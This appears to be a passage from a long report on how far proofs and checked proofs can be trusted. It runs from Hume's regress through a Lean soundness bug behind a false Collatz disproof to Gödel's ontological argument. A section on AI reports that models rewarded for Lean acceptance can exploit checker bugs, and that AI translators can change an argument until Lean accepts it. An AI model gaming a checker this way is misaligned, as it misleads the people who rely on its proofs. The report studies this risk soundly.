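Hume's second argument is that our estimate of our own reliability may also be wrong, so to be rational we must also judge how good we are at making such estimates. That judgement may be wrong too, and so on forever. Hume claims that each new doubt weakens the original belief until nothing is left. By "nothing" he means having no opinion either way, which on the modern scale is a credence of about 0.5, not 0.

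Hume didn't expect his argument to make anyone lose their beliefs. He says nature compels us to judge just as it compels us to breathe. He wanted to show that belief depends on feeling and habit more than on reasoning, because reasoning alone would destroy it.

Critics have been hostile to Hume's argument, and several of their objections are good. The philosopher David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself" on a genius, and *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes his verdict as extreme but not untypical.

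The oldest objection, from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, is that checking our reliability can raise our confidence. If you thought you were right 95% of the time and your records show 97%, you should become more confident in your solution, even though the records may contain mistakes.

Even if every new doubt did reduce our confidence, the reductions need not add up to much. If the first doubt lowers it by one percentage point and each later doubt lowers it by half as much as the one before, the total loss never exceeds two points.

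Hume also seems to overlook that a belief can be true even when our reasons for trusting it are mistaken. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true if our judgement of our own reliability is right and 50% likely if it is wrong, and that the same figures connect each judgement with the one above it. Each added level of doubt then lowers our credence in the claim by less than the one before, from 90% to 86%, then to 84.4%, and eventually towards a limit of 83.3%.

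Millican's own objection is that reason doesn't oblige us to start the regress. It makes sense to ask how often you solve equations correctly, because you have records. It may sometimes make sense to ask how accurate your past estimates of your reliability were. But nobody has records for the fourth or fifth level, and without new information you learn nothing by going up another level.

Millican also reports that most writers on the argument in recent decades think it at least partly defensible. William Morris, for example, argues that any stopping point is arbitrary unless our judgements at that point are infallible. His point has some force against someone who claims perfect certainty, but running out of relevant information is a good reason to stop.

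### A thousand steps and several readers

Hume gave no figures, but we can calculate some much as Avigad did for shorter proofs. If each step of a thousand-step proof has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole proof has no errors is about 37%.

Suppose that several people check the proof, that each catches 90% of the errors, and that the author corrects every error they find. With one checker, an average of 0.1 errors remain, and the chance of an error-free proof rises to about 90%. If the checkers miss errors independently, the second misses only a tenth of the errors the first missed, and so on. But they may all miss the same errors, so the table compares independent checkers with two other cases. In the middle column, half of the errors that each checker misses are ones that no checker would notice, and in the last column all of them are.

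| Checkers | Independent | Half of missed errors invisible to all | All miss the same errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

With a partly shared blind spot, a thousand checkers would do no better than about 95%. If a program has a bug, running it again is an extreme case of the last column. Kempe's readers were probably somewhere in between. Each of them could confirm that each swap was correct on its own, and it would have been natural for all of them to picture simple maps in which the rings don't cross.

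A fresh check by a different method is worth much more. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if a particular arrangement of countries passed a certain test. Heesch had already listed it as passing. Shimamoto asked for a new test anyway, and after 26 hours on the computer the arrangement failed.

### How often published arguments are wrong

There is more evidence on error rates in science and medicine than in mathematics. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collects some of it. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. One statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had mistakes,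 mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. A widely used search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that nobody found for nine years.

None of these figures applies directly to mathematics, where readers can check an argument without repeating an experiment. The four-colour problem had a second false proof, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880 and Julius Petersen refuted in 1891. But we can't work out an error rate from famous mistakes, because nobody counts the correct proofs.

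Formalisation is a better check on published proofs. Avigad reports that people who formalise them sometimes find minor errors and omissions, which they can then repair. This suggests that small mistakes are fairly common and that false theorems are much rarer. But the sample is biased, because people tend to formalise important theorems that many experts have already studied.

Beyond the safeguards described earlier, Avigad attributes this reliability to the fact that readers of an informal proof don't have to judge thousands of separate formal steps. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters' motives but not say how often the letter "p" occurs, and judging a proof is more like describing the motives. Authors help by leaving out what an expert already knows, so that readers can concentrate on what is new. They also try to make mistakes easy to spot.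 Avigad once heard the mathematician Jon Borwein present a computer's negative answer to a long sum with no negative terms, and everyone could see at once that something was wrong.

Larvor, in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts these observations but argues that they don't undermine criticism of the Standard View. That seems fair, since Avigad's safeguards would make informal proofs reliable whether or not correctness means that a formal version exists.

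### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Ord and colleagues start from a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The authors of such a report might have made a mistake, so the figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

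where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The same applies to the primality tests described earlier. After fifty rounds, a bug in the program is far more likely than an unlucky choice of bases, so further rounds hardly reduce the overall risk of a wrong answer.

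For a mathematical proof, let X be the statement that the theorem is false. A sound proof makes X impossible, so the first term is zero. Suppose a reader in 1880 thought there was a 5% chance that Kempe's proof was flawed. Because people had coloured many maps without needing a fifth colour, she also thought there was only a 10% chance that the theorem was false if the proof failed. Her credence in the theorem should have been 99.5%. After she read Heawood in 1890, it should have fallen back to about 90%.

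Reid, in *Reasoning* (1785), held that one demonstration is as good as a thousand and gains nothing from another, whereas probable arguments are stronger together, like the fibres of a rope. This is right about sound proofs considered as abstract objects. But a second proof or heuristic evidence can help a reader who isn't sure that a proof is sound. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about risk, that a second argument reduces the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first.

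They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the model may not fit the case, or the calculations may be wrong. In pure mathematics, the risk is mostly in the calculations. An argument about the physical world can fail in the other two ways even if every calculation is correct.

### Should anyone be completely certain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued in a 2008 essay that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds of the claim by ten. Starting from even odds, three such pieces of evidence give odds of 1,000 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%. Thirty give 10³⁰ to 1. A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can reach. If this is right, nobody should have a credence of exactly 1 even in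 2 + 2 = 4.

Standard probability theory, by contrast, gives every logical truth probability 1. It also requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate this requirement in *Logical Induction* (2016) with a digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then it is a 7 whatever else is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. No one who hasn't looked up the digit could meet this standard.

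The two positions are compatible if they describe different reasoners. Probability theory describes the perfectly rational person who, as Easwaran noted, would know every theorem in advance. Yudkowsky's advice is for people who make mistakes, and here it agrees with Hume's first argument. Cromwell's law, a statistician's rule against using probabilities of 0 and 1 except for logical truths and falsehoods, is a middle position. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest extending the rule so that extreme probabilities are acceptable only for statements that somebody has actually proved or disproved.

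Their method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, logical induction, treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "Goldbach's conjecture is true" pays $1 if the conjecture is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 90 cents means a probability of 0.9. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders buy and sell. The prices count as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading while risking only a limited amount.

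A trader who notices an unproved pattern can make money until prices reflect it. If no fast program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, since any other price would let someone profit by always betting the same way. The prices of two mutually exclusive statements eventually add up to no more than about a dollar, even while both are unproved. In the long run, the prices of provable statements approach $1 and those of disprovable statements approach zero.

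Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that a logical inductor strongly trusts its own reasoning. It can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without losing confidence in its other beliefs. This is further evidence against Hume's regress because it shows that a reasoner can consistently assess itself.

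Logical induction doesn't answer Hume's first argument, however, because it assumes that the process supplying the theorems never makes a mistake. If that process had accepted Kempe's proof, logical induction would have treated his result as settled. It is also impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues say. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and most of its good properties hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. They open their paper by asking how much Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes should raise our credence in the twin prime conjecture, but their method gives no usable figure.

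## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that a proof checker accepted

Logical induction needs a source of theorems that is never wrong. The closest thing in practice is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. But in July 2026 Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

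### How Lean checks a proof

One of the simplest theorems anyone can write in Lean takes a single line:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains each part. The theorem's name is `one_plus_one`. The statement comes after the colon, and the proof comes after the `:=` sign. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, works out both sides, gets 2 each time and accepts the proof. If we changed the 2 to a 3, the two sides would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

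Longer proofs go through three stages.

1. The author writes the statement, followed by instructions for proving it. These instructions, called tactics, can be as loose as "simplify this".
2. A large part of Lean called the elaborator carries out the tactics and produces a proof object, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's exact internal language.
3. The kernel reads the proof object and checks that it follows the rules and proves the statement.

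The kernel can do this without mathematical insight because Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then h applied to p is a proof of Q. To check this step, the kernel only has to confirm that p has the type that h accepts.

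With this design, a faulty tactic should do no harm, because the kernel should reject any bad proof object it produces. In *Trust*, Chris Bailey (writing as ammkrn) points out that the reader doesn't have to trust a program to trust the proof it produces, however complex the program is. The same goes for a proof from an AI system, as long as the kernel works.

### The disproof

The Collatz procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats with the result. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

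Extensive testing supports the conjecture, and so does a heuristic argument like the one for twin primes. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 gives an even number. We can always halve it once, a second time about half the time, a third time about a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two halvings. If the steps behave independently, each odd number in the sequence is typically about three quarters as large as the one before, so the sequence should shrink.

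On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to prove the Collatz conjecture false. The file had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes what followed in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026).

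In Lean, False is a statement that should have no proof. A checker that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept anything. Suppose we have proved both A and its opposite, not-A. From A we get "A or Q" for any statement Q, and since not-A also holds, Q must be true. Q could be the Collatz conjecture, its negation or 1 + 1 = 3. Gopinathan's short proof therefore showed that the fault was in the checker and had nothing to do with Collatz sequences.

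The file passed both checkers because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, which builds a new type out of other types. The old version of nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and newer versions no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

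The file did not fool people for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed it could find the cheat. It also reports that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" when he launched a company that relies on a different, formally verified checker.

### More bugs, and why AI finds them

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement. AI helped people find several in 2026, including seven in Rocq. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar published. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes.

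A mathematician writing Lean in the ordinary way would not have run into the Collatz bug, because the elaborator catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. The bug mattered only when a file sent the definition directly to the kernel. Years of honest use are therefore poor evidence that Lean will reject a false proof when someone is deliberately trying to get it accepted.

Developers train AI models by rewarding them when Lean accepts their proofs, so exploiting a bug earns the same reward as finding a proof. With a perfect checker, we wouldn't need to care who wrote a proof or why, but with real checkers it helps to know. Lean's reference manual recommends stricter checks for "malicious" proofs than for honest ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group.

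Two specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of an important result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. One thinks it will, because training will teach models to cheat. The other also expects cheating, but thinks a trick is unlikely to survive all the many ways Lean's users can inspect a suspicious proof.

### What a reader of a checked proof relies on

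Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted its proof is relying on four things.

1. The formal statement says what its readers think it says.
2. The axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them.
3. The kernel applies the rules correctly.
4. The compiler, operating system and hardware work as they should.

Whether a formal statement says what was intended is often the hardest thing to be sure of. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean version of Fermat's last theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, but it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

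A formal statement that doesn't match the intended one is more dangerous if it is true. To test this, Karazoupis deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, replacing exact equality with a subtraction that stops at 0. In this version, 3 + 3 counts as a match for 20, because 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The same two primes work for every even number from 6 upwards, so the statement is easy to prove. All six kernels in the test accepted the proof, and they were right to, because it was correct even though the statement was worthless.

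An ordinary reader could catch either mistake by trying a few numbers. In more advanced mathematics, just stating a theorem can be a large project. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's main library.

Trail of Bits, a security company, showed how the fourth assumption can fail. Its researchers used GPT-5.6 to find a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Lean lets users skip slow calculations by trusting compiled code, but it records this as an extra axiom, which readers can see by asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms.

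### What Gödel's theorem says about the axioms

Inconsistent axioms would be worse than a bug, because even a perfect kernel would then correctly accept a proof of False. Frege's axioms were inconsistent because they allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes two remedies from the following years. Ernst Zermelo's axioms restrict which sets exist. Russell's type theory, an ancestor of Lean's logic, makes the troublesome definition ungrammatical. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between the two approaches. Standard set theory can be expressed in a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory can be expressed in set theory with added axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore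 give a contradiction in the strengthened set theory.

This reduces one question of consistency to another, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how far anyone can go beyond that. By the theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but then we need a reason to think the stronger theory is consistent. Even a theory's proof of its own consistency would give us no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

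The reasons for believing that the axioms are consistent are therefore partly heuristic. Gödel showed how to assign a number to every possible proof, which turns "this theory is consistent" into "no number stands for a proof of 0 = 1". As with Goldbach's conjecture, a program can check each number, and one exception would refute the claim, but a long search has found none. Set theorists can also describe the sets that the axioms are meant to be about, which adds to the evidence but doesn't amount to a proof without assumptions.

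A consistent theory can also prove false statements. If T is a consistent theory of the kind Gödel considered, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" gives a theory that is still consistent, because otherwise T could prove its own consistency. But if a consistent theory proves a claim like Goldbach's conjecture, the claim is true. If there were an exception, the theory could also prove that by calculation, and so would contradict itself.

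These worries are remote for most proofs. Euclid's proof about primes needs only a small part of arithmetic and would still hold if the axioms about very large sets led to a contradiction.

### Do independent checkers help?

Proving that a kernel follows its rules is a different task from proving the rules consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a complete Lean checker written in Lean, so that he can prove theorems about it. The proof was unfinished in July, and the unfinished part included the kind of definition that caused the Collatz bug. Lean4Lean had copied the official kernel's treatment of these definitions, so it had the same bug. According to de Moura, completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

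As with human readers, a second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Lean4Lean shows how this can happen, because copying code also copies its mistakes. Kumar's file shows that a false proof can also exploit a different weakness in each checker.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that the second checker is worthwhile. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares storing huge proof objects for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down. In the Collatz case, the second checker also failed to catch the error. As of 30 July, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

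De Moura partly answered this in a postmortem published two days later, which reports that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam found in Lean's kernel. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a false theorem that somebody had believed, so Paulson's observation about actual use may still hold. But the search was a better test of what happens when an AI system is trying to cheat. De Moura also notes that the Collatz file relied on two distinct bugs and that an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

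Paulson mainly recommends putting less in the kernel. Isabelle derives complicated definitions from a few basic principles, using code outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles many such definitions directly, including the kind that caused the Collatz bug. Paulson's case seems strong, though Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Lean's developers have mostly responded by adding more checkers. A tool called comparator tests a submitted proof against a statement that the reader has written or checked separately, and it can run several kernels on the proof. Lean now comes with five kernels, two of them formally verified. According to Lean's (2026) release notes of 10 August, two of the bugs that the developers had fixed, including the Collatz one, could get past comparator if it ran only the official kernel.

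### Was the disproof ever a proof?

In June 2026 Lean's website still carried the claim that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The July incident is good evidence against that claim. People trust a kernel because experts have read its code, other programs give the same results, and its known bugs have been fixed. These are empirical reasons, and a new bug can weaken them. Hume doubted that people reliably apply infallible rules, and the same doubt applies to programs.

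The argument "Lean accepted this file, so the Collatz conjecture is false" was always heuristic by the definition used in this report. Its premise was true on 25 July and is still true, because that version of Lean did accept the file. But a further fact, the missing check, removed the reason to believe the conclusion. Someone who thinks proofs and heuristic arguments differ only in degree can add that any reader of a proof with millions of lines has only an argument like this one to rely on.

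However, Kumar's file never contained a formal proof that the conjecture is false. Every step of a formal proof has to follow the rules of the logic, and the file relied on a definition that breaks the rules of Lean's logic. De Moura calls the problem an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The developers fixed it by making the program enforce a rule that it should already have been enforcing, and nobody had to give up a theorem or change an axiom.

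As in the dispute over the four-colour theorem, one side seems right about the proof and the other about how confident its readers should be. Readers should be less sure of a proof that a checker has accepted when an AI system was rewarded for getting it accepted.

### What checking adds to expert reading

Some of the biggest mathematical results of 2026 were written by AI and have computer-checked proofs. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Tao recorded that in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blow-up without any outside force, also with a computer-checkable version. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional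 sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result is proved in Lean.

DeDeo and Duede's worry that a formal proof may not match the written one applies to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but a step in the written proof could still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out an expert checking a particular translation.

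In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems in them that have Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

The authors have retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Checking should catch this sort of mistake, but three papers are weak evidence that it does. Even if Lean code made no difference, the chance that all three retracted papers lacked it would be roughly one in five.

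Machine checking is most useful when a proof demands more attention than experts can give it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, so Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean, making only minor corrections. A referee has to understand a proof to verify it, but according to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified this one without fully understanding it.

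A second proof assistant can provide a further check. On 20 July, five days before Kumar's file appeared, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. The counterexample came out of work with the AI system Claude Fable. Lean versions appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in Isabelle. Isabelle has a different logic and kernel from Lean, so a bug in Lean could not have affected their verification.

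Formal checking also shifts what experts have to read from the proof to the definitions behind the theorem's statement. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof in Lean, written by AI, of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem with the 10,000-page proof. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would have been false. But a definition that let in too much could have made the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still needs to read the 5,600 lines.

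## Gödel's argument for God as a computer-checked proof

A proof assistant can check any argument stated in an exact symbolic language, even if it is not about mathematics. In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) used several such programs to check an argument for the existence of God. Kurt Gödel, who proved the incompleteness theorems, left the argument in a 1970 manuscript. It is an ontological argument, meaning that it tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God, without evidence about the world. Anselm, Descartes and Leibniz had made arguments of this kind.

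### Five axioms and five steps

The argument has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. Loosely, the positive properties are the ones a perfect being should have. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument has five axioms:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
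3. Being God-like is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The argument also uses three definitions. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a being is a property it has that necessarily implies every other property it has. A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, something with that essence must exist. Logicians read "necessarily" as "in every possible world", where a possible world is a complete way things could have been.

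The conclusion follows in five steps.

1. Something could have any given positive property. Suppose nothing could have some positive property, as nothing could be a round square. Then there are no exceptions to the claim that whatever has it also lacks it, so the property necessarily implies its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation is positive, which contradicts axiom 1.
2. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.
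3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose the being is wise. If wisdom were not positive, its negation would be, and the being would not be wise. So wisdom is positive, and by axiom 4 it is positive in every possible world. Anything God-like in any world is therefore wise, and the same goes for the being's other properties.
4. A God-like being has necessary existence, by axiom 5. So if there is a God-like being in one world, there is one in every world.
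5. By step 2 some possible world contains a God-like being. By step 4 every world does, including ours.

### Valid, consistent and inconsistent

Automatic provers found proofs of Scott's theorems, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also formalised the argument in Coq and Isabelle. This established that the conclusion follows from the axioms. The programs showed too that the argument needs weaker logical assumptions than those of S5, the system usually used for it. The last step requires only that if another world is possible from the standpoint of ours, then ours is possible from the standpoint of that one. An objection to S5's stronger assumptions is therefore not a reason to reject the argument.

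A program that searches for small models confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent. A simple example shows this without a computer. The example is a universe that contains one pebble and nothing else, and that could not have been different in any way. If a property counts as positive when the pebble has it, all five axioms are true and the pebble is God-like. But consistency gives almost no support to the claim that the axioms are true of our universe.

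Gödel's own axioms fail even this test. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the contradiction in them from the early 1970s until 2013, when the prover Leo-II found it automatically. They then needed considerable time to understand and verify the result.

The mistake is in the definition of essence. Gödel's manuscript requires only that a being's essence necessarily imply all the being's properties, not that the being have that essence. A property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself, implies every property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. A being could then have necessary existence only if something were different from itself, which is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence. But Gödel's axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and by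 step 1 every positive property is one that something could have.

Scott's definition includes the missing clause, which scholars believe Gödel left out by mistake. In autumn 2026, Benzmüller's *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* proved the contradiction again in Lean, along with every other named result from an earlier Isabelle study. An AI assistant, Claude, helped write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. The contradiction arises even in the weakest standard modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility), so the 1970 axioms can't be defended as Gödel wrote them.

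### Everything true becomes necessary

Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, which most readers find unacceptable. Philosophers call this modal collapse, and Jordan Howard Sobel was the first to point it out. Suppose you drank tea this morning. According to the argument, there is a God-like being, and one of its properties is being such that you drank tea this morning. Being God-like is its essence, so anything God-like in any possible world has this property too. Every possible world contains a God-like being, so you drank tea this morning in every possible world and could not have done otherwise. The same reasoning applies to any other truth.

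Provers have confirmed the derivation, so nobody who accepts Scott's axioms and logic can avoid the collapse. One could accept that everything is necessary, deny that "being such that you drank tea" is a property of God, or change the axioms. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each proposed a version that doesn't lead to the collapse. Anderson's allows a property and its negation both to fail to be positive. Fitting's applies "positive" to fixed sets of individuals instead of to concepts that can apply to different individuals in different worlds.

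A 2026 dispute shows how far a proof can advance such a debate. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and his co-author Gomes argued that the collapse is built into any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter and God generates it. Roughly, for every property, an ultrafilter contains either that property or its negation, but not both, and it also contains whatever its members jointly imply. God generates it if the positive properties are exactly the ones that every God-like being has.

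Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answers with a counterexample that has two worlds and one individual. We can adapt it by making the pebble that individual. The pebble exists in both worlds, and a property is positive in a world if the pebble has it there. The pebble is then God-like in both worlds, so a God-like being exists necessarily. But if it rains only in the second world, then "it is raining" is true there without being necessary, so there is no collapse.

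The example violates axiom 4, because the property of being such that it rains is positive in one world but not in the other. Benzmüller also proves that axiom 4 and the collapse are equivalent if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world. This settles the logical question, but a prover can't resolve the remaining disagreement about whether the fixed status of positive properties was part of the structure that Odifreddi and Gomes had in mind.

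### Where the doubt goes

Scott's version is not a heuristic argument by this report's definition. Its premises guarantee its conclusion, no new fact could overturn that conclusion while the premises all hold, and a program can check every line. In these respects it is as good as Euclid's proof about primes. Any reasonable doubt concerns the axioms and the meaning of "positive", and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo accept that discussing these "remains a human responsibility".

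The axioms do little to fix what "positive" means. They are true of the pebble's properties. If we replace "positive" with "not positive" in the assumptions, the same reasoning proves that a being with every non-positive property necessarily exists, as Benzmüller confirmed in Lean. With the original axioms, a variant of the argument proves that no such being exists.

Mathematicians also change their definitions, as they did with "polyhedron", but they can keep every version, each with its own theorems. Someone who wants to know whether God exists has to choose the right definition. Unless the axioms are true of a kind of perfection that we understand independently of them, the thing the theorem proves to exist may be as ordinary as a pebble.

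A reader who doubts the conclusion can also use the proof as a reason to doubt the axioms. Suppose you think each of the five axioms is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, but you are also 90% sure that there is no God-like being. The first belief makes it about 77% likely that all five axioms are true. But if they are all true then a God-like being exists, so that probability can't be higher than the 10% you give to the conclusion. You could resolve the inconsistency by becoming a believer or by rejecting an axiom, and the proof doesn't settle which you should do.

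This can happen in mathematics too. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Some mathematicians took this as a reason to doubt the axiom, but they all agreed that the result follows if the axiom holds. Few theorems give mathematicians this much reason to doubt the axioms they share.

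Philosophers have fewer ways to defend a disputed premise, because many of their premises are judgements about imagined cases. Suppose you look at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. You have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most people judge that you don't know the time. Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge is more than justified true belief rests on cases like this, and Easwaran thought the argument as transferable as any mathematical proof. But if somebody doesn't share the judgement, or thinks that a stopped clock gives no real justification, philosophers have no further proof to offer.

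### How much philosophers agree

Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the PhilPapers Survey in late 2020, 1,785 (23%) completed it. No answer to any of the 40 main questions reached 80%. The most popular, at 79.5%, was that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is wrong. Some other results follow, counting everyone who accepted or leaned toward an answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
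| --- | --- | --- |
| Does God exist? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
| Which logic is right? | Classical, 54% | Non-classical, 26% |

Even Gettier's argument has not convinced everyone, since 24% of those who answered still favoured the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Only 9% thought the ontological argument was the strongest argument for God. The row on logic is perhaps the most striking, because it means some philosophers could reject a rule of inference as well as a premise.

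Eleven years of further argument had moved opinion very little. Across comparable departments, the largest change since the 2009 survey was 7.5 percentage points, on a question about whether the standards for "knowing" something vary with context. (These are net changes, so people who changed their minds in opposite directions would cancel out.)

The survey probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the organisers picked well-known questions with several answers that people still defend. A survey of mathematicians about their open problems would find disagreement too. But once mathematicians have checked a proof, they nearly always accept the theorem too. They also tend to agree when a proof fails. Kempe, for example, accepted Heawood's objection to his own proof of the four-colour theorem. This agreement among mathematicians is a common observation rather than the result of a comparable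 survey, but the contrast is too large to be an accident of measurement.

Philosophers who examined Scott's version carefully would presumably agree that the conclusion follows from the axioms, since two proof assistants have verified that it does. But most of them don't share the axioms, so they can't accept the conclusion on that basis, as mathematicians can when a theorem follows from axioms they share.

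### Theorems about conflicting principles

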